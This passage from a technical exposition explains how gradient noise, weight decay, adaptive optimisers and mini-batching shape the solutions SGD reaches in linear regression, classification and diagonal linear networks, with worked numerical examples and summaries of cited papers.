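Redrawing the label noise at every step keeps the gradient noise from vanishing. Take a single training point $x$ with true label $y$, and let the error $\varepsilon_t$ at step $t$ have mean zero and variance $d^2$. Write $p_t=x^{\top}w_t$ for the prediction and $h=\eta\|x\|^2$. The SGD update is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,(p_t-y-\varepsilon_t)\,x,$$

and multiplying by $x^{\top}$ gives

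$$p_{t+1}-y=(1-h)(p_t-y)+h\,\varepsilon_t.$$

Each new label error is independent of the current prediction, so the variances add. If $0<h<2$, the variance of the prediction settles at a value $V$ that the next step leaves unchanged:

$$V=(1-h)^2V+h^2d^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{h\,d^2}{2-h}.$$

For $h=0.1$ and $d=1$, $V$ is about 0.053, so the predictions of two independent runs typically differ by about 0.3, no matter how long training lasts. The influence of the starting prediction is multiplied by 0.9 at each step and is below 1% after 50 steps.

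The label error changes only the multiple of $x$ that a step adds to the weights. The jitter therefore stays in the row space, however many training points there are, and the null-space part of the weights keeps its initial value. Predictions for inputs orthogonal to all the training inputs get no extra variance.

For small $h$ the variance is about $hd^2/2$, so it shrinks with the step size. If the step size goes to zero slowly enough, the weights still converge to $w_{\min}+Pw_0$, where $P$ is the projection onto the null space. For example, setting $h=1/t$ at step $t$ makes the prediction exactly the average of the labels so far, with variance $d^2/t$. Averaging the weights over $T$ steps at a constant step size also gives a variance of about $d^2/T$ for large $T$. In nonlinear models, redrawn labels can also push the weights steadily in one direction.

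### One pass with averaged weights

Averaging can also make SGD predict better than the minimum-norm solution. In *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021) study constant-step-size SGD that uses each of $n$ noisy examples once and returns the average of the weights over training. This average generally does not fit the data exactly, and it depends on the order of the examples.

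Let $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of the matrix $\mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]$ for the inputs, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the label noise. Up to constants, label noise adds at most

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+n\eta^2\sum_{i>k}s_i^2\right)$$

to the test error of averaged SGD, where $k$ is the number of directions with $s_i\ge 1/(\eta n)$. In those directions one pass is long enough to fit the labels, including their noise. In the others it barely moves the weights, so they absorb little noise.

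The minimum-norm solution has to fit all the noise. This does little harm if there are many weak directions to spread the noise among, but there are too few when the eigenvalues fall quickly. Zou and colleagues compare their bound for averaged SGD with Bartlett and others' 2020 lower bound for the minimum-norm solution. When $s_i=1/i^2$, the test error of averaged SGD approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, but that of the minimum-norm solution never does. When the eigenvalues fall only slightly faster than $1/i$, the test errors of both methods approach the lowest possible value. Zou and colleagues suggest that one-pass SGD works much like ridge regression, which adds an explicit penalty on the squared norm of the weights.

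### Weight decay

Weight decay applies such a penalty during training. Adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ now stands for the strength of the decay, changes the SGD update to

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t-\eta\,g_t .$$

Weight decay removes the prediction variance from initialisation only if training is long enough. Since $g_t$ lies in the row space, $Pw_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)Pw_t$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, each step removes 0.005% of the null-space part. After 10,000 steps, 61% of the null-space part and 37% of the variance it causes remain. After 100,000 steps, less than 1% of the null-space part remains, and its variance has fallen by a factor of about 22,000.

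The penalty also changes the destination. Its minimiser is

$$w_\lambda=X^{\top}(XX^{\top}+n\lambda I)^{-1}y,$$

which lies in the row space and approaches $w_{\min}$ as $\lambda$ goes to zero. In the three-dimensional example with $\lambda=0.1$, this model predicts 1.93 and 2.76 for the training labels 2 and 3. The gradients on the two examples are then nonzero and pull in different directions. Only their average balances the penalty, so every mini-batch smaller than the full dataset leaves some noise.

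Weight decay therefore replaces variance from initialisation with variance from data order. The new variance can be very small. With $\lambda=0.0005$, the errors in this example are about 0.0003 and 0.0013, so the gradients and their noise are tiny too. The same $\lambda$ can have a greater effect on large datasets, because the formula contains $n\lambda$. For 50,000 examples $n\lambda$ is 25, so the model fits only half of any pattern in the labels that lies along an eigenvector of $XX^{\top}$ with eigenvalue 25.

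### Other convex losses

In linear regression, the gradient on example $i$ is always a multiple of $x_i$. A general convex loss lacks this property. In 2020, Dauber, Feder and colleagues, in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, constructed one for which gradient descent from zero misses the nearest minimiser:

$$f(w)=\tfrac12\min_{a\ge0}\,(w-v_a)^{\top}\Sigma\,(w-v_a),\qquad v_a=\begin{pmatrix}a\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&\frac12\\ \frac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

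The minimisers form a half-line that runs to the right from $(0,1)$, the minimiser closest to the origin. But $\Sigma$ couples the two weights, so the first step is proportional to $(\frac12,1)$, and $w_1$ keeps increasing until $w_1\ge(1-w_2)/2$. From then on the gradient is vertical, so $w_1$ stays fixed while $w_2$ rises to 1. With very small steps, training ends near $(0.19,\,1)$.

Every example has the same loss here, so there is no gradient noise and all runs from zero reach the same point. This case contradicts the general claim that SGD always chooses the minimiser with the smallest value of some fixed, strongly convex penalty $r$, such as the squared Euclidean norm. If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and the half-line becomes a full line, gradient descent reaches $(0,1)$ instead. Both endpoints minimise both losses, so if the claim were true, $r$ would have the same value at each.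 But $r$ would then be lower at their midpoint because it is strongly convex, and the midpoint also minimises both losses, so the claim is false.

Dauber and colleagues extend the argument to almost any fixed penalty. They also construct problems in which no penalty explains why SGD predicts well, even if the penalty may depend on the data distribution. In those problems, the set of solutions that match SGD's training loss and penalty is too large for membership alone to guarantee anything about test error, although a standard theorem guarantees that SGD itself predicts well. These are worst-case constructions, and the minimum-norm result for linear regression still holds, but a result about implicit bias for one kind of loss need not apply to another.

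### Adaptive optimisers

Adaptive optimisers use past gradients to rescale the step for each weight separately. AdaGrad divides each component of the gradient by the square root of the sum of its past squares. RMSProp and Adam replace the sum with a running average, and Adam also averages the gradients.

In the three-dimensional example, AdaGrad with step size 1 first takes the step $(1,0,1)$ on $x_1$. The gradient on $x_2$ is then $-2\,(0,1,1)$. AdaGrad divides the third component by $\sqrt8$ and the second by 2, because the third weight had a large gradient in the first step. The resulting step, $(0,\,1,\,0.71)$, is not a multiple of $x_2$, and the weights leave the row space.

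When AdaGrad alternates between the examples, it converges to about $(0.42,\,1.42,\,1.58)$ if $x_1$ comes first and $(0.45,\,1.45,\,1.55)$ if $x_2$ does. Both solutions fit the data, but neither has the minimum norm. For the input $(1,1,0)$ they predict 1.84 and 1.90, while the minimum-norm solution predicts 1.67. The data order therefore affects AdaGrad's predictions even after an exact fit.

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, derive the exact solution that AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam converge to in a special case. They assume full-batch gradients, a start from zero, and data for which $X\,\mathrm{sign}(X^{\top}y)$ is a multiple of $y$. The first gradient is proportional to $X^{\top}y$, and the methods rescale it to a multiple of $\mathrm{sign}(X^{\top}y)$. By assumption, the new predictions are proportional to $y$.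 The remaining errors are therefore also proportional to $y$, so the next gradient is again proportional to $X^{\top}y$. All three methods converge to the solution in which every weight has the same absolute value, except for weights that never receive a gradient, which stay at zero. If both labels in the three-dimensional example are 2, this solution is $(1,1,1)$, whereas the minimum-norm solution is $(\frac23,\frac23,\frac43)$.

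Wilson and colleagues then construct a dataset on which this solution predicts badly. The labels are $+1$ or $-1$, with $+1$ more common. The first feature equals the label, and the next two are always 1. Each example also has features that no other example shares, one if its label is positive and five if it is negative. The adaptive methods give the first three features an equal weight of $\frac14$. A new example with label $y$ therefore gets a score of $\frac14(y+2)$, which is always positive, so the model assigns every new example to the positive class. With six positive and four negative training examples, the minimum-norm solution gives the first three features weights of about 0.76, 0.09 and 0.09. It scores new positive examples at about 0.93 and new negative ones at about −0.58, so it classifies all of them correctly.

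In 2018, Shah and colleagues reversed the ranking simply by shrinking the labels and the informative feature from $\pm1$ to $\pm\frac1{32}$. With ten training examples, gradient descent classified 63% of new examples correctly, because the minimum-norm solution makes little use of such a small feature. An AdaGrad variant that enlarges the steps for features with small gradients classified all the new examples correctly, although its weights were tens of thousands of units from the minimum-norm solution.

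Some forms of rescaling keep the weights in the row space. Shah, Basu and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* that full-matrix AdaGrad does so, because it rescales along combinations of past gradients rather than along individual weights. They also prove that adding a squared-norm penalty to the loss removes the difference between adaptive and plain full-batch methods. The penalised loss has a single minimum, which every such method reaches from any start if its step size is small enough. This need not hold for AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient.

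### Classification and the maximum margin

Data with labels $\pm1$ are separable if some weight vector satisfies $y_ix_i^{\top}w>0$ for every example. On such data, training with the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, makes the weights grow without limit. Only their direction affects which class the model predicts. The counterpart of the minimum-norm solution is the Euclidean maximum-margin direction, which maximises

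$$\min_i\frac{y_i\,x_i^{\top}w}{\|w\|_2}.$$

It is also the direction of the shortest $w$ for which $y_ix_i^{\top}w\ge1$ for every $i$.

The logistic loss leads SGD to this direction because the gradient on an example shrinks like $e^{-y_ix_i^{\top}w}$, so the examples closest to the boundary between the classes dominate the updates as the weights grow. Nacson, Srebro and Soudry (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that SGD with a fixed step size converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction for almost all separable datasets, whether it draws examples with or without replacement. This holds for any batch size, provided the step size is small enough for that batch size.

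Data order and initialisation therefore have no effect on the limiting direction, but convergence is extremely slow. The distance from the limit shrinks like $1/\log t$, so halving the distance that remains after a million steps would take about a trillion steps. The null-space part of the initial weights becomes negligible only because the rest of the weight vector grows, roughly like $\log t$, so runs of realistic length can still differ in direction.

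### Adam with full batches and single examples

Full-batch Adam has a different limit. Late in training the gradient $g$ changes slowly, so Adam's running average of gradients is close to $g$ and its running average of squared gradients is close to $g^2$. Adam divides the first by the square root of the second, which leaves roughly the sign of each component, so all the weights move by about the same amount. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that full-batch Adam converges to the $\ell_\infty$ maximum-margin direction, where the margin is measured relative to the largest absolute weight instead of $\|w\|_2$.

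Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*, show that this result can fail when Adam uses one example at a time. The running average then contains the squares of single-example gradients, and the average of squares differs from the square of the average. If Adam averages the squares over many passes, its total update over one pass is approximately proportional to

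$$-\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\sqrt{\sum_i\nabla\ell_i(w)^2}},$$

with the squares, root and division taken separately for each weight.

The clearest construction from Baek and colleagues uses four inputs, all with label $+1$: $(1,1,1,1)$, $(2,2,2,-2)$, $(3,3,-3,-3)$ and $(4,-4,4,-4)$. Within each input, all components have the same absolute value. The gradient on a single example is a multiple of its input, so the squared gradient is the same for every weight. When Adam uses one example per step, its denominator therefore rescales all the weights' updates equally, and it behaves like gradient descent with varying emphasis on the examples. Baek and colleagues prove that it converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction if the loss goes to zero and the step size falls at a suitable rate. For these inputs, that direction is $(19,13,11,5)$, up to scale. Full-batch Adam instead approaches an $\ell_\infty$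 maximum-margin direction, which gives the first two features equal weight.

On other data, single-example Adam may follow neither rule. For ten random Gaussian inputs with 50 features, Baek and colleagues found that it converged to a third direction, which they could predict from the data. On another dataset it still converged to the $\ell_\infty$ direction. The batch size changed Adam's limiting direction, but the data order apparently did not, since the limit was the same in their experiments whether Adam cycled through the examples, reshuffled them on every pass or drew them with replacement.

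The theory's prediction for general data assumes training on single examples and a very long running average of squares, and it omits the small constant that software adds to Adam's denominator to avoid division by zero. As the gradients shrink, that constant eventually dominates the denominator, and a 2021 result that Baek and colleagues cite shows that full-batch Adam then converges to the Euclidean direction. *Watch Your Step*, a paper from November 2026, reports that Adam's bias also depends on the step-size schedule.

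A simpler optimiser, signSGD, shows why batch size matters here. It moves every weight by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of that weight's mini-batch gradient. In *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, Li, Tang and Zou (2026) apply it to two examples that become $(1,-\epsilon)$ and $(-\epsilon,1)$, with $0<\epsilon<1$, when each input is multiplied by its label. A step on the first example moves the weights along $(1,-1)$, and a step on the second moves them along $(-1,1)$. Weights that start at zero therefore always have the form $c\,(1,-1)$, which can classify at most one of the two examples correctly. Full-batch steps move the weights along $(1,1)$, which classifies both correctly.

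Plain SGD avoids this failure because its mini-batch gradients average to the full gradient, whereas their signs do not average to the full gradient's sign. Li and colleagues prove that averaging gradients over many steps before taking the sign brings the result close to the full-batch limit, even with small batches. The gap shrinks as the average covers more steps or the batches grow. Baek and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2025 for batches in a fixed order.

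## How can gradient noise change which solution SGD reaches?

In linear regression, mini-batches cannot change the solution because every step stays in the row space. That argument fails when a model multiplies trainable weights together. The simplest such model is the diagonal linear network, which is linear in the input but has coefficients that are each a product of two weights. In this network, gradient noise has much the same effect as starting from smaller weights. Two runs that start from identical weights but use different mini-batches can both fit the data exactly and still give different predictions on new inputs.

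### A linear predictor built from products

The network predicts $x^{\top}\theta$ for an input $x$, where each coefficient is $\theta_j=u_jv_j$. It amounts to a two-layer neural network with no activation function and a diagonal first-layer weight matrix. Writing $u_j=p_j+q_j$ and $v_j=p_j-q_j$ gives

$$\theta_j=p_j^2-q_j^2 .$$

Training $p$ and $q$ is equivalent to training $u$ and $v$, up to a factor of two in the step size, but easier to analyse. All the $p_j$ and $q_j$ start at the same positive number $\alpha$, called the starting scale, so every coefficient starts at zero.

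Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, study how noise affects this model. Their loss on each example is a quarter of the squared error, which keeps the updates tidy. If $r_i=x_i^{\top}\theta-y_i$ is the error on example $i$, an SGD step on that example is

$$p_j\leftarrow(1-\eta\,r_ix_{ij})\,p_j,\qquad q_j\leftarrow(1+\eta\,r_ix_{ij})\,q_j .$$

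In linear regression the step was a multiple of $x_i$. Here each component of $x_i$ is also multiplied by the current weight, so large weights move faster than small ones. The directions available to SGD therefore change during training, so the weights no longer stay in a fixed row space.

### What training minimises without noise

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. To see where it ends, follow the product $p_jq_j$ and the log ratio $z_j=\ln(p_j/q_j)$, which together determine the coefficient:

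$$\theta_j=p_j^2-q_j^2=2\,p_jq_j\sinh z_j .$$

A small step multiplies $p_j$ and $q_j$ by factors that almost cancel, so in the limit the product stays at $\alpha^2$. The same step changes $z_j$ by $-2\eta r_ix_{ij}$, which means that $z$ is always a combination of the training inputs. The row-space argument therefore still works, but for $z$ instead of the coefficients. Gradient flow ends at the interpolating solution for which

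$$\theta_j=2\alpha^2\sinh z_j,\qquad z=X^{\top}a\ \text{ for some }a.$$

Woodworth and colleagues showed in 2020 that this solution minimises a function known as the hyperbolic entropy:

$$\phi_\alpha(\theta)=\frac14\sum_j\left[\theta_j\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\frac{\theta_j}{2\alpha^2}-\sqrt{\theta_j^2+4\alpha^4}\right].$$

The derivative of $\phi_\alpha$ with respect to $\theta_j$ is $\frac14\mathrm{arcsinh}(\theta_j/2\alpha^2)$, which equals $z_j/4$ at the end of training. The gradient $z/4$ lies in the row space, so it is orthogonal to the null space. An interpolating solution that minimises $\phi_\alpha$ among all interpolating solutions must meet this condition, and because $\phi_\alpha$ is strictly convex, only one solution does, so training ends at the minimiser.

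The starting scale determines the shape of $\phi_\alpha$. For coefficients much smaller than $\alpha^2$, the derivative is proportional to the coefficient, as for the squared Euclidean norm. For much larger coefficients, the derivative grows only logarithmically, so the penalty on a coefficient is almost proportional to its absolute value, as in the $\ell_1$ norm. A large $\alpha$ therefore leads to a solution close to the minimum-norm solution (the lazy regime, where the weights barely move relative to their size). A small $\alpha$ leads to a solution close to the one with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, which usually has many zero coefficients.

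Take a single training example with input $(1,2)$ and label 2. Gradient flow reaches $\theta_1=2\alpha^2\sinh z$ and $\theta_2=2\alpha^2\sinh 2z$, with $z$ chosen so that $\theta_1+2\theta_2=2$. The prediction for the new input $(1,0)$ is just $\theta_1$:

| Solution | Coefficients | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum Euclidean norm | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 |
| Scale 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | 0.394 |
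| Scale 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | 0.097 |
| Scale 0.05 | (0.049, 0.975) | 0.049 |
| Scale 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | 0.010 |
| Minimum $\ell_1$ norm | (0, 1) | 0 |

The table assumes the same scale for both coefficients. A single training example also produces no gradient noise, because every batch is the same. The table shows only how a change of scale, whatever its cause, would alter the prediction.

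### How mini-batches shrink the scale

When the steps have a finite size, the two factors no longer cancel. A step on example $i$ multiplies the product $p_jq_j$ by

$$(1-\eta\,r_ix_{ij})(1+\eta\,r_ix_{ij})=1-\eta^2r_i^2x_{ij}^2 .$$

Unless the step is very large, this is between 0 and 1 whether the error is positive or negative, so the product can only shrink. Let $r_t$ and $x_t$ be the error and the input at step $t$. By the end of training, the starting value $\alpha^2$ has become

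$$\alpha_{\infty,j}^2=\alpha^2\prod_t\left(1-\eta^2r_t^2x_{t,j}^2\right).$$

The log ratios $z$ still lie close to the row space, so SGD ends near the interpolating solution that minimises the hyperbolic entropy with the effective initialisation scale $\alpha_\infty$ in place of $\alpha$. Each coefficient has its own $\alpha_\infty$.

Gradient noise affects the shrinkage, which depends on the square of the mini-batch gradient with respect to the coefficients. Because the noise averages to zero, the squared mini-batch gradient equals, on average, the squared full gradient plus the variance of the noise. Full-batch gradient descent with a finite step size also shrinks the scale, but mini-batches shrink it more when gradients differ between examples.

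The order of the examples matters too. Return to the three-dimensional example, with inputs $x_1=(1,0,1)$ and $x_2=(0,1,1)$ and labels 2 and 3. Start every $p_j$ and $q_j$ at 0.5, and alternate between the two examples with step size 0.2 until the network fits both:

| Solution | Coefficients | Prediction at (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum Euclidean norm | (0.333, 1.333, 1.667) | 1.667 |
| SGD, $x_1$ first | (0.235, 1.235, 1.765) | 1.470 |
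| SGD, $x_2$ first | (0.217, 1.217, 1.783) | 1.435 |
| Gradient flow | (0.198, 1.198, 1.802) | 1.396 |
| Minimum $\ell_1$ norm | (0, 1, 2) | 1.000 |

The two SGD runs start from identical weights and fit the data exactly, but their predictions for the new input differ. If $x_1$ comes first, the error is $-2$, and the first step multiplies $p_jq_j$ by 0.84 for the first and third coefficients. If $x_2$ comes first, the error is $-3$, and the first step multiplies $p_jq_j$ by 0.64 for the second and third. After training, the effective scales are about $(0.45,\,0.41,\,0.37)$ in one run and $(0.48,\,0.38,\,0.37)$ in the other.

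All of these scales are below 0.5, yet both runs end further from the $\ell_1$ solution than gradient flow does. The third feature appears in both examples, so its scale shrinks the most. The hyperbolic entropy penalises a coefficient more when its scale is smaller, but the $\ell_1$ solution has a large third coefficient. Shrinking the effective scales brings the solution closer to the $\ell_1$ solution only if they all shrink by a similar factor.

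### The effective scale in continuous time

Pesme and colleagues model SGD in continuous time, as gradient flow plus random fluctuations, rather than analysing its individual steps. They choose the fluctuations to resemble the gradient noise, so the fluctuations are proportional to the current weights and die out as the training loss goes to zero. They simplify the noise by treating the contributions of different examples as independent and equally large.

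For small enough step sizes, they prove that this process converges with high probability to an interpolating solution, which is not obvious because the loss is not convex in the weights. The solution minimises the hyperbolic entropy with effective scale

$$\alpha_\infty=\alpha\,\exp\left(-2\eta\,\mathrm{diag}\left(\frac{X^{\top}X}{n}\right)\int_0^\infty L(\theta_s)\,ds\right).$$

This comes from the product formula. When the loss $L$ is a quarter of the mean squared error, the average of $r_t^2x_{t,j}^2$ is roughly $4L$ times the $j$-th diagonal entry of $X^{\top}X/n$. Replacing each term by this average turns the product into an exponential whose exponent is $-4\eta^2$ times that entry times the sum of the losses. If time $s$ advances by $\eta$ at each step, $\eta$ times this sum becomes the integral. Taking the square root halves the exponent.

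The integral is the area under the training-loss curve, so the scale shrinks more when training is slow. Pesme and colleagues prove that when $\alpha$ is small, the integral is of order $\|\theta_{\ell_1}\|_1\ln(\|\theta_{\ell_1}\|_1/\alpha^2)$, where $\theta_{\ell_1}$ is the interpolating solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. Under a further assumption, they show that the ratio $\alpha_\infty/\alpha$ is at most a positive power of $\alpha^2/\|\theta_{\ell_1}\|_1$, so noise helps most when the weights start small. When $\alpha$ is large, they observed that the integral goes to zero, in which case SGD and gradient descent reach the same solution, as in linear regression.

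Pesme and colleagues tested the theory on 40 training examples with 100 Gaussian features, of which only five affected the label. They ran gradient descent once and SGD twice, all from $\alpha=0.1$. All three runs fitted the training data, but both SGD runs had a lower validation loss than gradient descent. The two SGD runs differed only in their random choice of examples, but reached different solutions. The SGD run with the larger loss integral had the lower validation loss, as the theory predicts.

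A second experiment tested the formula more directly by starting full-batch gradient descent at the effective scale calculated from the losses of an SGD run that began at $\alpha=0.01$. Gradient descent reached approximately the same solution as SGD. This suggests that the effective scale captures nearly everything about the mini-batch sequence that affects the final predictor, at least for data of this kind.

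Pesme and colleagues prove only that the effective scale is smaller with noise, although they describe the noisy solution as always generalising better than the gradient flow solution. Better predictions also require that the true coefficients are sparse and that the diagonal entries of $X^{\top}X/n$ are similar, as they are for Gaussian features of equal variance. In the three-dimensional example, these entries are $\frac12$, $\frac12$ and 1. If the true coefficients were $(0,1,2)$, gradient flow would come closer to them than either SGD run.

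The proof relies on SGD noise changing $z$ only along the training inputs. Noise of equal size in every direction would push $z$ out of the row space, and the solution would no longer minimise the hyperbolic entropy. Label noise redrawn at every step also changes $z$ only along the training inputs, and it shrinks the scale further if it fades enough for training to converge.

### Large step sizes

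The continuous-time model is accurate only for small steps, and the theorem's limit on the step size includes a factor of $1/400$. But Pesme and colleagues ran their experiments with the largest steps for which training converged. Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, closed much of this gap between theory and experiment by analysing the mini-batch updates directly. They prove that whenever SGD converges to an exact fit, the product formula gives its effective scale for any batch size and any sequence of step sizes, though for very large steps the formula uses absolute values of the factors. They also account for the small amount by which $z$ leaves the row space, which under mild conditions shifts the reference point of the minimisation by no more than the square of the starting scale.

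Even and colleagues measure the reduction in scale by the gain, $\ln(\alpha^2/\alpha_\infty^2)$, which has one entry for each coefficient. For Gaussian inputs with $d$ features of variance $\sigma^2$, they show that the expected sum of these entries is of order

$$\frac{\eta}{b}\,\sigma^2d\,\ln\left(\frac1\alpha\right)\|\theta_{\ell_1}\|_1 .$$

The ratio $\eta/b$ is the effective temperature from linear regression, but here it influences the final solution. At the same step size, single-example SGD has roughly $n$ times the total gain of full-batch gradient descent.

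A larger total gain does not always help. Even and colleagues trained the network at different step sizes on 20 examples with 30 features, three of which affected the label. Larger steps lowered the test loss of SGD but raised that of gradient descent. Both had small effective scales at large step sizes, so the total gain cannot explain the difference.

The explanation lies in how the gain is spread over the coefficients. Suppose that the true coefficients are $\theta^{\circ}$ and the inputs are standard Gaussian. At the start, when every coefficient is zero, the full gradient is approximately $-\theta^{\circ}$, so its square is close to zero for every irrelevant feature. The squared gradient on a single example has the average

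$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x^{\top}\theta^{\circ})^2x_j^2\right]=\|\theta^{\circ}\|^2+2(\theta_j^{\circ})^2 .$$

If three true coefficients are 1 and the rest are 0, the squared full gradient is about 1 for the relevant features and 0 for the others. The squared gradient on a single example averages 5 for the relevant features and 3 for the others. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the scale mainly for the relevant coefficients, so they are penalised more heavily. SGD shrinks all the scales by more similar amounts, so the penalty stays closer to the ordinary $\ell_1$ norm.

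This calculation covers only the first step. In simulations, Even and colleagues found that the early steps largely determine how the gain is spread, but they did not prove it. Gradient descent and SGD differ most just below the step size at which training diverges. Gradient descent then oscillates for a long time along the relevant coefficients, which keeps adding to their gain and pulls them towards zero, whereas SGD's oscillations are spread evenly over all the coefficients.

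A different argument links large step sizes to small $\ell_1$ norms without assuming a small initialisation. SGD can settle only at a solution where its noise does not push it away. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that for diagonal linear networks with any initialisation scale, such solutions have an $\ell_1$ norm of at most about $1/\eta$ for step size $\eta$. When the features do not have mean zero, gradient descent may have a similar limit, so this bound does not always distinguish SGD from gradient descent.

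### How much a smaller scale changes the solution

The effect of a smaller scale on predictions depends on how quickly the solution approaches the $\ell_1$ solution. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, proved upper and lower bounds for gradient flow that agree on the rate. They assume that all coefficients have the same scale and that the $\ell_1$ solution is unique. In the notation used here, the distance to the $\ell_1$ solution shrinks in proportion to

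$$\alpha^{2(1-\rho)},\qquad \rho=\max_{v\ne0,\;Xv=0}\ \frac{-\sum_{j\in S}\mathrm{sign}(\theta_{\ell_1,j})\,v_j}{\sum_{j\notin S}|v_j|},$$

where $S$ is the set of nonzero coefficients in the $\ell_1$ solution. Moving away from that solution along a null-space direction $v$ makes some zero coefficients nonzero, which raises the $\ell_1$ norm, but it can also reduce coefficients in $S$. The number $\rho$ is the largest share of the increase that such reductions can cancel. It is always below 1.

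For the single training example $(1,2)$, the null space is the line spanned by $(2,-1)$. Starting from the $\ell_1$ solution $(0,1)$, raising the first coefficient by 2 lowers the second by 1, so $\rho=\frac12$ and the distance is proportional to $\alpha$. This matches the table, where the prediction falls from 0.097 to 0.049 when $\alpha$ is halved. If $\rho$ were 0.9, halving $\alpha$ would reduce the distance by only 13%.

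Matt and Stöger found that $\rho$ was very close to 1 in their experiments with noisy labels, so even a large reduction in the effective scale may leave the solution far from the $\ell_1$ solution. This problem does not arise in networks with $D\ge3$ layers, where each coefficient is a difference of $D$-fold products of weights that start at $\alpha$. The distance to the $\ell_1$ solution is then proportional to $\alpha^D$, whatever the value of $\rho$.

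In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) extended the analysis of actual SGD steps to any number of layers. Mini-batch SGD again reaches the solution that gradient flow would reach from a different starting point. The change in starting point depends on the whole path, and their bound on it is proportional to the largest step size. The proof for SGD covers only networks whose coefficients cannot be negative, although they expect it to extend to the general case.

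Bartolomaeus and Rauhut also give reason to doubt that the effect is always large or helpful. In their full-batch experiments with 100 features and 20 examples, the theoretical limit on how far the solution's $\ell_1$ norm can exceed the minimum depended much more on the starting scale than on the step size, which had an almost negligible influence. They also point out that the change is largest for the coefficients that move most during training, which penalises the coefficients that a sparse solution needs.

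The initial weights can also change which norm is minimised. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) covers deep diagonal networks, and two-layer ones with more general initial weights. As the initial weights are set closer to zero, the gradient flow solution approaches the minimiser of a modified $\ell_1$ norm.

### How much runs disagree

No general formula gives the prediction variance that data order causes in these networks. The effective scale explains the result of a finished run, but calculating it requires the errors at every step, so it cannot predict the result of a new run.

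A simplified case shows what is missing. Suppose that all the diagonal entries of $X^{\top}X/n$ equal $c$, so the scale is uniform, and let $I$ be the loss integral of a run. Then $\ln\alpha_\infty=\ln\alpha-2\eta cI$. If $I$ varies little between runs, the prediction variance at a fixed input is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]\approx\left(2\eta c\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\ln\alpha_\infty}\right)^2\mathrm{Var}(I).$$

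The derivative is easy to compute. In the one-example table, a 10% change in a scale of 0.1 moves the prediction by about 0.01. But $\mathrm{Var}(I)$ is unknown, because Pesme and colleagues' bounds give only the order of magnitude of $I$. When coefficients have different scales, the variance also depends on how those scales vary together.

The effect of data order also depends on the initialisation. It is substantial when the weights start small and disappears when they start very large. The interaction term $V_{AB}$ between data order and initialisation is therefore generally positive.

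*High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of training, in which SGD uses a new Gaussian example at every step. As the number of features grows, the test loss of every run gets closer to the same deterministic curve, even at large fixed step sizes. In the paper's simulations, the continuous-time model of Pesme and colleagues becomes less accurate as the step size increases.

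When SGD trains on an unlimited supply of new examples in which every feature varies, all runs that reach zero test loss must agree, because only one set of coefficients achieves it. With a fixed training set that has many interpolating solutions, runs can fit the data exactly and still reach different coefficients.

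## Do neural networks trained by SGD end at minimum-norm solutions?

Neural networks trained by SGD do not generally end at minimum-norm solutions, although under some conditions SGD ends close to the interpolating solution nearest to its starting weights. The answer depends on whether "minimum-norm" means the smallest weights that fit the data, the fitting weights closest to the starting weights, or the fitting function with the smallest norm. These are equivalent for linear regression started from zero. They differ for neural networks, which normally cannot start from zero because, in a multi-layer network without bias terms, every gradient is zero there and training never begins.

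A network with two weights that predicts $f(x)=uvx$ fits a single training example with input 1 and label 1 whenever $uv=1$. All such weights give the same function, $f(x)=x$, so the learned function always has the smallest possible norm. The smallest such weights are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, with length 1.41. Starting from $(2,0)$, gradient flow keeps $u^2-v^2$ constant and ends at $(2.06,\,0.49)$, whose length of 2.11 is far above the minimum. This endpoint is 0.489 from the starting weights, almost as close as the nearest solution, $(2.11,\,0.47)$, which is 0.487 away.

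### The trained function in the lazy regime

A very wide network can fit its data by changing each weight only slightly. Let $w_0$ be the starting weights and $f_0$ the function that the network computes with them. For small changes, the output is approximately

$$f(x)\approx f_0(x)+\phi(x)^{\top}(w-w_0),\qquad \phi(x)=\nabla_w f(x,w_0).$$

This is a linear model. Its weights are the change $w-w_0$, which starts at zero, its features are $\phi(x)$, and its labels are $y-f_0(X)$, the part of the training labels that $f_0$ does not already fit. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix with rows $\phi(x_i)$. By the row-space argument, training to an exact fit gives

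$$w-w_0=\Phi^{\top}(\Phi\Phi^{\top})^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

Define the kernel $K(x,x')=\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(x')$, usually known as the neural tangent kernel. Substituting the change into the first equation gives the trained predictor:

$$f(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

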